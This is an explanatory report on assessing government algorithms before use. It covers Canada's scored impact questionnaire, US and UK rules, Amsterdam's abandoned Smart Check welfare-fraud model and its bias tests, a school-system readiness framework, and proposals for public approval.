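Canada's assessment produces a numerical score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, publishes the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The department adds up its risk points, out of a maximum of 169, and deducts 15% from its total if it earns at least 80% of the 77 points for risk-reducing measures. The result as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

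A department answers the questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it publishes the results. It has to review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. It must also consult its lawyers from the concept stage.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the scores for a model used to manage the workload of Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. The model got 30 points for risk and 29 for risk-reducing measures, which was too few to qualify for a deduction from its risk score. The risk score is about 18% of the current maximum and about 24% of the 126-point maximum in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 version of the questionnaire. Both percentages put the model at Level I, where the department did not have to get an outside review or tell people it was using the model.

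Much can depend on a few answers. Suppose a department plans to use a riskier system, a model that flags benefit claims for investigation, and scores it as follows.

| Risk area | Invented score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | 30 | 52 |
| Data | 25 | 55 |
| Total | 90 | 169 |

The total is 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for risk-reducing measures, just over 80%, the deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and the model drops to Level II. With 61 points, the department would get no deduction and the model would stay at Level III.

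That one point has large consequences. The next table shows some of the requirements in the 2024 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
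| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

With 62 points, the department in the example could let the software make final decisions and launch it without special approval, neither of which it could do with 61.

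The questionnaire can also understate risk when a department lacks information, because a department that does not know an answer has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about risk-reducing measures, since the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. For questions about risk, however, it makes the system look safer. If the supplier in the example refused to describe its data and answering "unknown" removed six risk points, the total would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the model would drop to Level II without having become any safer. Anyone may reuse the questionnaire, and an institution that does so should give unknown risks the highest score.

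Departments choose their own reviewers, who may come from universities, other public bodies or private firms. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* expects reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest. People the Secretariat consulted about its third review of the directive asked for stronger oversight, better assessments and a check on whether the existing requirements work. The team in charge of the assessment calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

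### American agencies and British departments

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum to federal agencies, M-25-21, that covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. The assessment states the expected benefit and examines the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. It also includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. If the system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but must give written reasons and report the waiver.

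The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and directs agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Both memoranda bind only federal agencies, so they do not govern how states such as Michigan or Tennessee buy Medicaid systems.

The UK relaxed its law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which created what the government calls a "more permissive framework" for decisions made without human involvement, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* notes an exception for decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records. People can still contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene, but only if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Ministers can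 define meaningful involvement by regulation. The regulator published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

Government policy separately requires central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. The records follow a format called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Claimants and journalists can use them to find out that a tool exists, but departments write their own records, and nobody has to check that they are accurate.

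### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Published assessments show whether institutions have filled in the form, but not how many bad systems the process prevented, partly because an institution that drops a project early may never publish anything. Amsterdam's Smart Check is unusually informative because the city assessed the system thoroughly, tried it on real applicants, abandoned it and let journalists examine the results.

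Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. At the time, caseworkers made this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and unannounced home visits. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center.

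The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual facts, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, also lists assessments of data protection, human rights, AI risks and information security.

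The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some of the facts it had planned to use, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

### What the tests found

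The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then checked the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city had decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group. Other definitions of fairness can give opposing answers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* illustrates this with these figures for the original model.

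| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

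To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other applicants. On the city's measure, this removed most of the difference between nationalities. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

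In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was about as good as they were at finding cases worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs stopped the project.

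Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would wrongly flag about 18 more women than men, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged more people than that, chance would be a less likely explanation. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped settle the question but exposed more applicants to a model that might be discriminating against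 them.

Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the applications in the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says they did, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced their screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's bias with the caseworkers'. A pilot meant to show that a model is fairer than staff needs that comparison.

Amsterdam estimated the cost of the project at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. These figures cover both building and assessing the model, and are approximate because several existing teams shared the work. The total comes to roughly €330 for each application in the pilot.

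Smart Check is evidence both for and against assessment. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code for checking whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam did check, found the bias before the model affected anyone, and stopped the project within months when a new bias appeared. But it stopped because of the measured results, after the official reviews had approved the project. The register entry now lists the system as "out of use" but still contains the claim, which the pilot did not support, that the model is better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

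### Assessing the institution as well as the model

Most of Amsterdam's reviews concerned the model. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) argues that the institution needs to be assessed separately. The researchers, who work at the Philippine education department's centre for AI research, describe two projects in a large public school system. Both models worked well enough in development to continue, but the school system was not ready to use them widely.

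The first project estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team visited one school and built an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools took over six months more, because the team had to negotiate access and approval at each site and fit its visits into the school calendar. The system has since reached about a dozen schools. The data may still not represent children elsewhere, and a photograph that suggests a problem is of little use if no qualified person can see the child.

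The second project analyses recordings of children reading aloud to identify those at risk of falling behind. It replaced an earlier idea that failed because the necessary data did not exist. Before wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's score, a comparison with existing screening, safeguards against stigmatising labels and a way to refer children for help. They also asked for rules on consent and deleting data, and a plan for continuing the project if the leadership changed.

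From these cases, Legara and colleagues derive five things to check in the institution:

- whether it has the approvals, trained staff and procedures to use the system;
- whether it can obtain representative data and keep them up to date;
- whether qualified people can review the outputs and act on them;
- whether it has money for maintenance after the pilot;
- whether the law permits this particular use of the data.

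They do not combine the answers into a score. One missing condition, such as a legal basis for sharing data, may rule out deployment, while a shortage of trained operators may only limit it to a pilot. This avoids a weakness of Canada's questionnaire, where many small points can offset one serious problem. It also relies more on the assessors' judgement, so Legara and colleagues recommend including frontline staff and an external reviewer.

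The evidence for the framework is limited to two projects in one school system, which the researchers used both to develop the five checks and to illustrate them. Neither system has reached wide use, so the cases cannot show that an institution that passes all five checks will succeed. But failures elsewhere fit the argument, because they involved problems that testing the software alone would not have found. HMRC had a workable way to screen its child benefit cases but lacked the experienced staff to carry it out, and New Zealand's welfare ministry could not process the forms it had asked people to send.

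### Public approval before use

Green wants a stricter procedure than any of the four sets of rules. For high-stakes uses, an agency would have to publish a written case for the algorithm, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved that case through a democratic process.

In the written case, the agency first considers whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition even if it were accurate. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for the task and is open to inspection, with a higher standard where errors could do more harm. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is not trustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm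 is trustworthy, software can do most of the work. In the mixed cases, people should keep making the decisions unless experiments show that the algorithm improves them. An agency that relies on human reviewers also has to show, before adoption, that they can do what it expects of them.

Smart Check shows why the public's part in this procedure matters. City councillors learned of it in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" and had no vote. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Under Green's procedure, the city would have had to answer these questions publicly before applying the model to anyone.

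The case also raises a difficulty for Green about who should give the approval. The Participation Council, which spoke for the people the system would affect, opposed the project, and the project manager doubted that it would ever have agreed. An elected city council might have approved the project, since taxpayers also have an interest in correct payments. If affected groups had a veto, they could block a system that treated them better than caseworkers do, but if they could only advise, the city could ignore them again. A reasonable compromise would be to let elected representatives decide, but require them to answer the affected group's objections in writing before they vote.

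### Paperwork, self-interest, delay and cost

Critics of Smart Check said that the city had used every recommended tool and still continued with a bad idea. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that correcting bias for one characteristic could leave it in place for combinations, such as migrant women. More paperwork would not have addressed his concern. An assessment is more than paperwork only if it includes a measured result that could stop the project and someone with the power to stop it sees that result. Smart Check's pilot met both conditions, but Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not guarantee either one.

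An institution that assesses its own system also has a stake in the result. Its staff may have spent years on the project and promised savings from it, and the example from Canada shows how a slightly generous answer could remove the need for special approval. Outside reviewers help, but privacy law may prevent them from seeing the case records. Amsterdam partly solved this by letting Lighthouse Reports write tests, which the city ran on the real data, returning only the totals, but the journalists still had to trust the city's figures. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, partly because it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. An institution should therefore archive the data, code and settings behind every assessment so that people can check it later.

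Delay also does harm, because the existing process keeps making mistakes. But some of the delay in the school projects came from collecting data the models needed anyway, and launching earlier would have meant using them on children unlike those in the training data. Canada and Green both reserve their strictest requirements for high-stakes decisions. This spares minor tools most of the delay, but it works only if the institution classifies its systems honestly.

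Amsterdam spent €535,000 on the system, which is a lot for one that never went into regular use, but less than a quarter of the yearly savings the city had expected. IJmker recalled a colleague's suggestion that the city could have spent the money on staff to contact people personally. The Participation Council pointed out the low rate of fraud before the first test. The city could have risked less money by comparing, before it built anything, the share of cases worth investigating in its training data with the share in ordinary work.

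A final objection is that governments hold software to a higher standard than people. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, makes this point about Amsterdam, which stopped Smart Check and went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Stopping the model was still reasonable because it was no more accurate than staff, but it did not help the people whom staff wrongly investigate. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions and has postponed it several times.
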